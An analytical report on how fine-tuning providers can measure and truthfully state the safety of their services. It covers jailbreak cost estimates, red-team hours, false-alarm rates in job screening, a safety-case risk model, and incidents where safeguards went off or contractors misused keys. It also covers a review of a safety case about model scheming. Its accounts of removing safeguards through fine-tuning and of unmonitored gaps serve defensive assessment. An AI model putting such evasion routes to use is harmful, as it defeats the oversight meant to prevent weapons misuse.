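They apply this only to successes, but the same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much evidence a test with no successes provides. With an overlap of 0.1, 300 trials count as fewer than ten independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 27%. A provider that runs 300 small variations on one attack learns a lot about that attack but little about other attacks.

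Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as ones that work on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the rule of three, they estimate with 95% confidence that an attacker with their tools would have to spend more than $14,200 to find one.

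That figure is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 random combinations worked, an attacker would need 333 tries on average, but about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 33. A provider that publishes such a figure should call it an average.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the clean test, which deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. The 3/n limit applies to attackers like the testers, and the person who found this jailbreak may not have been like them.

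### Rare attacks and false alarms

Checks on a fine-tuning API also affect honest customers, who probably submit nearly all the jobs. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs a year, 10 of them malicious, and its checks detect 60% of the malicious jobs but also wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless jobs | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

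Only about one flagged job in 168 is malicious. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, for the same reason, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins, under reasonable assumptions. A provider could also mislead readers by truthfully announcing that it had flagged more than 1,000 suspicious jobs, because most readers would imagine far more than six attacks.

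If the provider automatically rejected every flagged job, it would turn away about 1,000 harmless jobs to stop six malicious ones. Human review seems more practical. At half an hour per job, it would take about 500 hours, or roughly a quarter of one person's working year. But a reviewer who has approved 150 harmless jobs in a row may well approve the next one even if it is malicious. The provider could measure how often reviewers miss malicious jobs by secretly adding test jobs to the queue. If reviewers recognised 90% of the malicious test jobs, the whole process would detect 54% of malicious jobs, and the provider should claim that figure instead of 60%.

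A lower threshold for flagging jobs catches more attackers but requires more reviews. The auditing agent's measured detection rate rose by only about four percentage points when its false positive rate went from 1% to 5%. On 100,000 jobs with 10 malicious ones, that would mean about 4,000 more false alarms for 0.4 more malicious jobs caught, or roughly 10,000 extra reviews per additional malicious job. At an illustrative $50 a review, the provider would pay about $500,000 to catch each one. That could be worthwhile if the job might help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it would produce rude jokes. The provider should therefore set a lower threshold for stronger models and more dangerous subjects, and state which threshold its claim refers to.

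Auditing each flagged job a second time automatically might reduce the reviewers' work. This would cost the provider very little, since a simple version of the auditing agent cost about $1 per audit. But it helps only if the second audit makes different mistakes from the first, and a toxicologist's harmless data could easily look alarming both times.

The provider can also look at flags by account. If all 10 malicious jobs came from one account, the chance of flagging at least one would be over 99.9%, although the first job would still have a 40% chance of getting through. But a business that submits ten harmless jobs has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so closing accounts after a single flag would most often hurt the customers who submit the most jobs.

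### Choosing a unit

The simplest measure is the share of attacks blocked, and it's also the easiest to inflate. Suppose a provider blocks 20 of 50 difficult attacks, or 40%. If it adds 450 easy attacks to the test and blocks them all, the share rises to 94%, even though the service hasn't changed.

A common test would help prevent this. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that applies the same criteria to a system with and without attacks. But *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that attacks tested with the same questions and graders can still have unequal resources. Researchers often keep each method's original settings, so one attack may get many more attempts than another.

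Testers' hours measure effort more directly. The table shows some published figures for how long experts at the UK AI Security Institute took to get past the safeguards of chat models. The first two come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), and the third from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

| Model | Type of harm | Expert time |
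|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time of the 2026 article | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The time needed to break the model rose about fortyfold between the first two models, from ten minutes to seven hours, which is real progress. But the ten minutes were spent finding and applying a publicly known weakness, and the seven hours were spent developing a new attack, so the first figure is closer to a test of Tier 1 and the second to a test of Tier 2. Seven hours is about one working day, and a Tier 2 attacker has weeks. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though copying a published one might take minutes.

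None of these times is for a fine-tuned model, and they may not carry over to one. The institute found that the time needed varied greatly with the provider, the type of request and the kind of access. It says that one kind of access, fine-tuning APIs, may add weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

The dollar cost of an attack is a measure everybody understands. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that it also allows comparisons between companies, which have mostly described safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with their previous one. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,200 for the two strongest models.

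The estimated costs depend heavily on how the attacker works. For chemistry requests to Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimated $102 if the attacker first screens each jailbreak on a few requests and $719 if the attacker doesn't. Expertise mattered even more, since 385 of the expert's 500 combinations (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, and they describe the costs as relative, not as prices any attacker would pay. The calculation covers only the fees for using the models, not the expert's time.

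Measuring an attack only by how much money it costs would leave out human work, which would be a serious omission for fine-tuning. Where rejected jobs are free, an attacker might spend three weeks and almost no money. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the computing operations that an attack needs to reach a given success rate. This is useful for comparing automated attacks, but it also leaves out human work.

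The share of harmful tasks completed is closest to what the public cares about, because it measures what the attacker gets. It is comparable across providers only if they use the same tasks and grading scale. Clymer and colleagues grade an answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. That works well for one provider, but a GPT-4.1 answer that scores 1 may be much less dangerous than a newer model's answer that scores 0.5. To compare providers, graders would need a fixed standard, such as what an expert would need to know to complete the task.

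Clymer and colleagues also plot the requests each tester has completed against the hours spent, which combines two of these units. This plot is probably the best basis for comparing fine-tuning providers, if the same outside team tests each service with the same tasks and limits on accounts, jobs and money. The team should test the services in a varied order, since it will get better with practice. Suppose the testers complete a tenth of the tasks after 30 hours on one service and after four hours on another. A real attacker might work twice as fast as the testers or a tenth as fast, but the first service would still probably be harder to misuse.

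## How should a safety case limit its claim about tuned models?

If skilled testers need 30 hours to get past a provider's safeguards, the provider still has to work out whether 30 hours would stop anyone from doing serious harm. Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case to connect test results like this to a level of risk. It covers a hypothetical developer that sells an AI assistant customers can prompt but not train. A fine-tuning provider could reuse much of the argument, but some of the evidence would not hold for a model that customers can train.

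### The argument from the top down

The developer accepts that the assistant, without safeguards, could give meaningful help with some kind of large-scale harm. It therefore can't argue, as Anthropic does for its ASL-2 models, that the model is too weak to matter much. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of this harm above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

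- The assistant can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- As long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the assistant won't push the risk above T along that route.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the evidence is about whether the safeguards and procedures work. The developer argues that its tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work, that its risk estimate will stay below the threshold T for at least the next month, and that it will correct any problem within a month of identifying it.

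Clymer and colleagues define a novice as one person with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000, which is also the budget limit for Tier 2. They put no limit on the novice's skill with AI models, so their novice is close to a Tier 2 attacker who is a beginner in, say, biology.

An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, including all the work that doesn't involve the AI. An attempt in which a Tier 1 attacker got past the safeguards in three days and spent four months on the rest would count, but one by someone who could cause a disaster over a weekend would not. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem, so a provider worried about quick cyberattacks would need a different argument.

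To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each member of the red team tries to get useful answers. The result is a curve for each tester showing requests completed against hours spent. Where the developer can't imitate real novices exactly, it mostly makes the testers' job easier. They can start with the easiest requests, use anything a novice could find or buy, and learn their score after each submission. The developer hires them for their skill at evading safeguards and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, because a shareholder would profit if the safeguards passed.

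The developer patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, but a tester with a working method could complete the whole set of requests before the next patch. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three completed requests, which makes the testers' job harder. Clymer and colleagues consider this fair because experts in their example judge that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. That judgment is harder to believe for a tuned model, because an attacker who expected to lose access to it could ask hundreds of questions on the first day and read the answers later.

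### From hours to harm

The developer then estimates how much harm to expect in a year:

> risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how long attempts last, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. To get the uplift, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant.

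The red team's curves affect p(t). If a novice can use Q answers a day and needs r of them, the work takes r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards add E(r), the time it takes to evade them for r requests:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The subscripts "pre" and "post" refer to the assistant before and after the developer adds safeguards. For example, a novice who needs 60 answers and can use two a day has 30 days of work. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 120 as on day 30 with an unguarded assistant. In this model, safeguards use up time, and some people stop before they get far enough, but success never becomes impossible.

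In an example with invented numbers, novices make ten attempts a year, seven lasting one month and three lasting six months. Without the model, a one-month attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a six-month attempt has a 1% chance. An unguarded model raises these chances to 0.5% and 5%.

| Situation | One-month attempt | Six-month attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.037 |
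| Unguarded model | 0.5% | 5% | 0.185 |
| Safeguards that take three months to evade | 0.1% | 3% | 0.097 |
| The same safeguards, plus a fine-tuning route that takes one month | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.142 |

The first total is 7 × 0.001 + 3 × 0.01, and the others are calculated the same way. With the safeguards on, people who give up after a month get no use out of the model, so their chance of success is the same as without it. People who continue for six months have three months left after evading the safeguards, which gives them a 3% chance. The uplift is 0.097 − 0.037 = 0.060, or about one extra success every 17 years.

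Equation 2 in Clymer and colleagues' paper, which gives the risk without an assistant, seems to have the wrong subscript. It uses the chance of success with an unguarded assistant, although the paper defines a separate symbol for the chance with no assistant. A developer who used the equation as printed would calculate 0.097 − 0.185 = −0.088 and conclude that releasing the model prevents disasters. The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone who copies the formula should correct the subscript.

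### The cheapest route sets the claim

The last row of the table adds fine-tuning. If a customer can get a model without safeguards after one month of work on training jobs, a six-month attempt has five useful months left and a 4.5% chance of success. The uplift rises from 0.060 to 0.105, or about one extra success every nine and a half years. The safeguards then remove 29% of the unguarded model's uplift, down from about 60%.

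The provider hasn't weakened its chat safeguards. If it improved them until they took five months to evade, the total would still be 0.142, because attackers would use the fine-tuning API. A safety case for the chat service would therefore no longer describe the risk from the model, even if every test in it was accurate.

If getting a harmful tuned model took four months, however, attackers would do better with the chat service, and the total would stay at 0.097. The provider could then argue that fine-tuning adds no risk beyond what the chat service already poses. This claim is easier to defend than one about the total, because the number of attempts and the damage from each, which are among the hardest numbers to estimate, are the same on both sides of the comparison. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, every total in the table would be ten times higher, but the order of the rows wouldn't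 change.

These figures are for the case where everyone takes the easier route. If only one of the three people making six-month attempts knew about the fine-tuning route, the total would be 0.112. A provider shouldn't rely on the lower total, since a single public post about the route could raise it to 0.142.

The wording of the top claim also matters. Clymer and colleagues sometimes say that the service does not pose risk above a threshold T, and sometimes that it does not increase risk above T. If T were 0.12 expected successes, the service with fine-tuning would fail if T applied to the total risk (0.142) and pass if it applied to the increase (0.105). A provider that chose the wording after seeing the results could make almost any borderline service pass.

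Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This fits fine-tuning poorly, because a training job also costs money, needs an account and may teach the tuned model something new. The shape of the curve is likely to differ too. An attacker who has to evade a chat filter may have to repeat some of the work for each request, while one who has obtained a harmful tuned model has done most of the work before the first request, unless filters still screen the answers. So if testers got nothing during their first 100 hours, the provider couldn't assume they would get only a little during the next ten.

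### A month to respond

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, so Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody published a method that defeated all of them. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because attempts take time. A developer that reacts within one month, by restricting access if necessary, would therefore be fast enough. They say the one-month figure is arbitrary and developers should choose their own.

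Opening a fine-tuning API reduces this margin. In the example above, suppose all safeguards fail at once and expected successes per year then rise linearly to the unguarded figure of 0.185 over six months. This is cruder than the published simulation. With a threshold of 0.15, a provider that starts at 0.097 has about three and a half months to react, while one that starts at 0.142 because it also offers fine-tuning has just over one month.

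Responding is also harder for a fine-tuning provider than for the developer of a chat assistant, whose users all get an improved filter immediately. When the provider improves its check on training data, the models that passed the old check still exist. For the argument to hold, the provider has to find the harmful ones among perhaps tens of thousands and shut them down within the month.

### What is the claim about?

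*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object. The object is fairly obvious for the developer of a chat assistant, but a fine-tuning provider could make its claim about the base model, the service as a whole, or every tuned model.

A safety case should limit its claims about the base model to what the model cannot do even after skilled people have tuned it. There is only one base model, which is an advantage, but fine-tuning customers don't use it as it stands, and training can change its good behaviour.

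Customers would probably most like to hear that every tuned model is safe, but that claim is almost impossible to support. If each of 100,000 tuned models had a 99.999% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 37%. In the earlier example of a provider with 100,000 jobs a year, the checks missed four malicious jobs out of ten, so the claim would already be false. A provider can reasonably promise that it tests every tuned model, because it controls the testing, but it can't promise that every model is harmless.

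The remaining option is to make the claim about the service, meaning the named base models together with the training methods, checks, filters, account rules and response procedures. This is usually the best choice. A claim about the service can allow for an occasional harmful model, if such models are rare enough and the provider shuts them down fast enough to keep the expected harm below T. It also fits the uplift model, which adds up risk over a year rather than model by model.

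Lee and colleagues divide claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based ones, and they expect the types to overlap in practice. In plain words, a provider can assert that something is true, limit the conditions under which it is true, or say what a model can and can't do. A claim about a fine-tuning service could easily contain all of these:

> Our fine-tuning service adds less than T to the yearly risk from novices. This holds for supervised fine-tuning of Model M with the serving filters on and at most 20 jobs per customer. Tuned versions of Model M can't give meaningful help to experts.

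Separating the parts is useful because different events would make them false. A newly published attack could refute the assertion about yearly risk. If an engineer removed the limit of 20 jobs for one large customer, the stated conditions would no longer hold. If the provider replaced Model M, it would need new tests to support the sentence about experts. A provider that had written down these dependencies could tell which evidence to renew. Without that record, it would probably leave everything as it was rather than start again.

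The customer's position is worse than the provider's. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on models that somebody else maintains and may change without notice, so they can't freeze the system they have assessed. An insurer that writes its own safety case for a tuned model needs the provider to announce changes to the checks as well as the model.

### Which subclaims have to change?

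Clymer and colleagues support their subclaims with short statements of evidence. Two of these statements are reasonable for a chat assistant but false for a fine-tuning API.

One part of the safety case concerns whether the model behaves in tests as it will in use. It rules out tampering with the training data on the grounds that anyone able to do this is unlikely to want to help novices build weapons. But the customers of a fine-tuning API supply training data, and the malicious ones want that kind of help.

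The other part of the safety case supports the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues write that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that fine-tuning customers could override many of these safeguards. A provider that copied this part of the safety case would be assuming that the attack it is worried about can't happen.

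The table lists these changes and others that a provider would need. The last two rows have no counterpart in the original.

| Subclaim for a chat assistant | What a fine-tuning provider has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds risk only by helping novices along one route | Customers' data can't open another route or make the model useful to experts | Capability tests after specialists have tuned an unguarded copy |
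| The test requests represent what attackers want | The test jobs also cover every training method and setting on offer, including repeated tuning | A list of everything the service permits, with results for each item |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | This is also true for customers with exemptions | Test jobs on the live service |
| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers | They are capable in both machine learning and the harmful field | Testers' qualifications, budgets and hours |
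| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | This holds even when the customer wants the model to pass the tests and misbehave later | Tests in which the red team chooses the training data |
| The developer corrects problems within a month | It can also find and shut down existing tuned models in that time | Timed drills |
| None | No other route to the same model is cheaper than the ones tested | The same testers try the chat service, the fine-tuning API and both together |
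| None | Attackers gain little from models that honest customers have weakened by accident | Tests of a random sample of customers' models, with their consent |

The last row matters because many tuned models end up in products that strangers can use. If a shop trains a model on its product descriptions and puts it in a public chatbot, an attacker might find that the chatbot refuses less than the original model did. Limits on jobs and checks on new customers wouldn't apply to that attacker, who never opened a fine-tuning account. Clymer and colleagues' red team couldn't discover this kind of problem, because every tester uses the same assistant.

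Claims that the testers are capable and the assumptions are cautious depend heavily on the judgement of experts chosen by the provider. The provider may choose well, but outsiders have reason to want a second opinion.

### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how outside review can catch an overly broad claim. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but found that its top claim was much broader than what DeepMind seemed to mean.

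DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't give a date or event after which the argument would no longer hold, even though DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked.

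A fine-tuning provider could easily leave the same gaps in its claim. "Tuned models" might mean only the small added adapter or the whole product with its filters. "Customers" might or might not include a reseller's thousands of users. A narrower claim would sound less impressive, but a reviewer could check it.

The reviewers also looked for unproven assumptions behind the argument. DeepMind had assumed that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would stop anyone less stealthy. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. These cases show that one step in the argument was too strong, though they don't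 show that Gemini was dangerous.

Safety cases for fine-tuning may contain a similar theory, that harm requires an attacker who gets past the checks. The shop with the weakened chatbot is a counterexample because the shop didn't evade any checks.

A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI systems automating research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found that the section did not adequately support it.

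Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research.

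An assurance claim needs evidence as well as a true conclusion. A provider might say that its tuned models pose little risk and be right only because nobody has tried to misuse them yet. METR handled corrections well when Anthropic planned to revise the automated R&D section of its risk report. It published its original review alongside an updated one, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which keeps the main criticism, so readers can see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic made any changes.

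According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports since 29 April 2026. The trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

### The surface Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, published on its website on 14 August, contains the clearest public example of a safety argument that failed because of something it left out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, locates the failure in section 4.5.8.2.2 and the resulting correction in section 4.6.1.

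Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who chat with its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of this traffic until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The outside companies vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have been hired before April 2026.

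The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a record of the exchanges the classifiers would have flagged. The February report appeared while this was still going on. In it, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the saved conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most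 conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. The random sample is also small. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 conversations is consistent with problems in up to about a tenth of the red-teaming conversations.

Anthropic nevertheless changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new assessment's wording as "low but not negligible". Anthropic explained that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that finding this gap made it more likely that others existed. It lowered its confidence without finding any confirmed misuse. That seems right, because a company that discovered an eleven-month failure by accident or late review has evidence that it may also be slow to notice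 the next one.

A second incident on the same platforms supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it couldn't respond until it got the outsider's tip.

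The correction is easy to confuse with another change in the August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act harmfully, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed that rise to recent cybersecurity incidents, but added that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It was updating its view of the current risk, whereas with the biological rating it was saying that what it had published six months earlier was too optimistic.

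In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the subclaim that failed was that the safeguards would stay in place. Anthropic's tests of the classifiers could all have been accurate, since they measured how well the classifiers worked where they were running. The failure also shows a weakness in the one-month response, because the month starts only when the developer identifies a problem. If a gap goes unnoticed for eleven months and takes another month to fix, attackers have a year to exploit it.

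Something similar could happen in many parts of a fine-tuning service, including resellers, web consoles, saved snapshots and internal test accounts. It could also happen through Anthropic's exemptions from its fine-tuning checks. A safety case should list every such place and limit its claim to those listed, so that a reviewer can at least see if one is missing. The provider should also make sure that a setting that exempts a customer from blocking can't turn off logging.

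Finding surfaces that nobody has listed is harder. The provider could search its billing or computing records, which should include every training job and request regardless of route, for traffic that no check has recorded. For the listed surfaces, it could submit a known harmful test job to each one every week. If somebody looked at the results, a check that had stopped working would go unnoticed for about a week at most.

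## Which statements could a provider truthfully make today?

A provider could truthfully make some useful statements about its fine-tuning service today, mostly about its checks, the models it offers and the attackers it excludes. Statements about what attackers can achieve would be more informative, but they need tests that no provider seems to have published for a complete fine-tuning service. The six example statements below use invented dates and figures.

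### Checks and models

> We screen every uploaded dataset and test every tuned model before anyone can use it.

OpenAI already says something close to the second half of this statement. Anthropic couldn't say the same, because it turns off its checks for a few customers. Some services promise much less. Thinking Machines, which tunes models for customers, reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" in its *Service Terms of Use* to monitor how they use the service, so it could comply with those terms without looking at a dataset.

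To support the word "every", a provider needs a list of all its training jobs and a record of both checks for each one. A computer can easily compare 100,000 pairs of records, so the auditor doesn't need to rely on a sample. The list of jobs should come from billing or computing records, because the setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers for its contractors also turned off the logging.

Even if the statement is true, it doesn't establish that the service resists anyone.

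> Customers can fine-tune only models that we judge unable to give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, even after specialists have tuned them without safeguards. We therefore do not rely on screening to prevent these harms.

The claim that tunable models are too weak to help an attacker could cover every tier of attacker, including states, but it depends on which models the provider offers. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists the models that customers could tune in November 2025. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, although its leading model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI offered versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but not GPT-5. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in the comparison, so it would have had to show that even this model was too weak to help.

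The statement has the best published support for Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models that Anthropic considers low-risk even if attackers have full access. It is probably true of this model, but the part about specialists still needs testing.

The statement must also define "serious help", because a provider can change the definition. In 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold, according to The Next Web. If a provider had written "all our tunable models are below our threshold", a revision like this would have changed the meaning of that sentence even if the wording stayed the same.

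The statement also leaves out every other harm. A model may be quite useful to a hacker even if it is nearly useless to someone making a weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes cyber misuse that involved its small Haiku models as well as the larger Sonnet and Opus models.

### What testers achieved

> In February 2027, 59 beginners in chemistry tried to misuse our service. They used only published methods, and each had one account, $1,000 and five days. None produced a fine-tuned model that completed more than a tenth of our fixed set of chemical-weapons tasks.

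This covers Tier 1 attackers who are beginners in the harmful field. Fifty-nine failures are just enough to support "fewer than 1 in 20" with 95% confidence.

The statement describes the result of a past test, so a new attack can't make it false. Only a mistake in the test could, such as a grader missing a successful attack. But readers will reasonably treat the statement as a prediction about next month's attackers, and newly published instructions could make that prediction wrong. The provider should give the statement an expiry date and withdraw it earlier if somebody publishes a method that works.

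The test would take 295 working days of testers' time. At an illustrative $800 a day, plus up to $1,000 for each tester to spend, it would cost at most $295,000, which a large provider could easily afford.

The limit of a tenth of the tasks is a judgement. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic was most concerned about methods that extract accurate answers to "the majority of questions" in a field. A provider with a majority limit could pass the test even if its tuned models completed 40% of the tasks. Anthropic expects that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, but acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. This uncertainty is another reason to publish results for several limits.

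> Five people skilled in both machine learning and chemistry attacked the complete service, each with $30,000 and three weeks. The fastest succeeded after 34 hours, and two never succeeded.

Tier 2 attackers have roughly these resources. The statement includes the fastest time because the fastest attacker matters most, and an average would hide that attacker's result. Reporting only the average of the three successful times would also leave out the two testers who failed, making the service look weaker than it was.

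Some attackers will probably need less than 34 hours, so that figure is not a minimum. If the next attacker is as capable as the five testers, each of the six people is equally likely to be the fastest, so the attacker has a 1 in 6 chance of beating all the testers. With 50 such attackers, the chance that at least one beats all the testers is 50/55, or about 91%.

The UK AI Security Institute's times for chat models are the closest published evidence, but they don't cover fine-tuned models. The figure would also go out of date quickly, since a better AI assistant could shorten the work. A provider should name the assistants its testers used and repeat the test when a much stronger assistant comes out.

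### Vetting customers

> Only customers whose identity and purpose we have checked can tune Model M.

Vetting is a common form of access control. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists it alongside tiered access and staged release. OpenAI's decision to close fine-tuning to new customers also restricts access, but this isn't vetting, because a long-standing customer may never have had to explain what they want the model for.

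OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, is a good current example of vetting, although it doesn't cover fine-tuning. Part of the programme gives approved users models that refuse fewer hacking requests. A criminal would want such a model for much the same reason they would want one fine-tuned to weaken its safeguards.

OpenAI has two levels of approval. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but Daybreak Red, which reduces refusals on stronger models, is normally only for approved organisations. A specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and its API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Customers cannot buy guaranteed approval. Reduced refusals stay off until an approved customer switches them on. Customers may use them only for authorised defensive work and may not resell access or pass it on to outsiders.

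The requirements for individuals are fairly strict. OpenAI asks for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small sign-in device whose credentials can't be copied to another device. Similar rules for fine-tuning would make it harder for a Tier 2 attacker to collect accounts, because each account would need a different person's identity. They would do less against a Tier 3 group that owned a real company.

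Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected, how long the problem lasted or whether anyone unsuitable gained access. OpenAI was right to remove access before they reapplied, but until it did, a claim that it had properly vetted every user may have been false.

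Someone else can also get hold of a vetted customer's access. Anthropic pays outside companies to search criminal markets for leaked API keys, particularly those from organisations exempt from its classifiers. Its ASL-3 rules allow a version with weaker safeguards for trusted users only if other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic's examples of these controls include vetting, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan.

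Published terms show what a provider asks of applicants, but not how many dishonest applicants it approves. To measure that, a provider could pay testers to apply under false pretences. It could then add the result to the statement, such as "We rejected 28 of 30 test applications from people with false identities or purposes." The test would not cover customers who apply honestly and later decide to misuse the API.

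### Saying whom the service may not stop

> We do not claim that this service resists organised groups or states.

Any provider could truthfully say today, with hardly any evidence, that it does not claim to resist certain attackers, such as states. But this disclaimer can mislead readers into concluding that the service resists everyone else. Readers also can't tell from it how much the excluded attackers would gain from the service, which for states depends largely on what they can already do with open models. A provider that has tested nothing should write, "We have not tested this service against attackers of any kind."

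| Statement | Tiers | What would show it false | When it expires | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dataset screened, every model tested | No resistance claimed for any tier | One job without a record of both checks | When the checks or routes into the service change | Providers' descriptions, but apparently no public audit |
| Only weak models can be tuned | Potentially all, for the named harm | A tuned model gives serious help | When the models or the definition of serious help change | Fairly good for Claude 3 Haiku |
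| Result with published methods | Tier 1 | An error in the test | After three months, or when a new method works | None for a complete service |
| Specialists' hours | Tier 2 | An error in the recorded times | After three months, or when a much stronger AI assistant appears | None for a complete service |
| Only vetted customers | Mainly Tiers 1 and 2 | An unvetted customer trains a model | When the vetting rules change | Terms of similar schemes, but no test results |
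| No resistance claimed | Excludes Tiers 3 and 4 | Almost nothing | When the provider makes a claim about these tiers | None needed |

### Repairing common wordings

**"Secure"** usually refers to protecting the customer's data. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* says customers can "privately and securely customize" models. Its security considerations mainly cover encryption and access to the customer's jobs and files, but also include alerts for jailbreak prompts.

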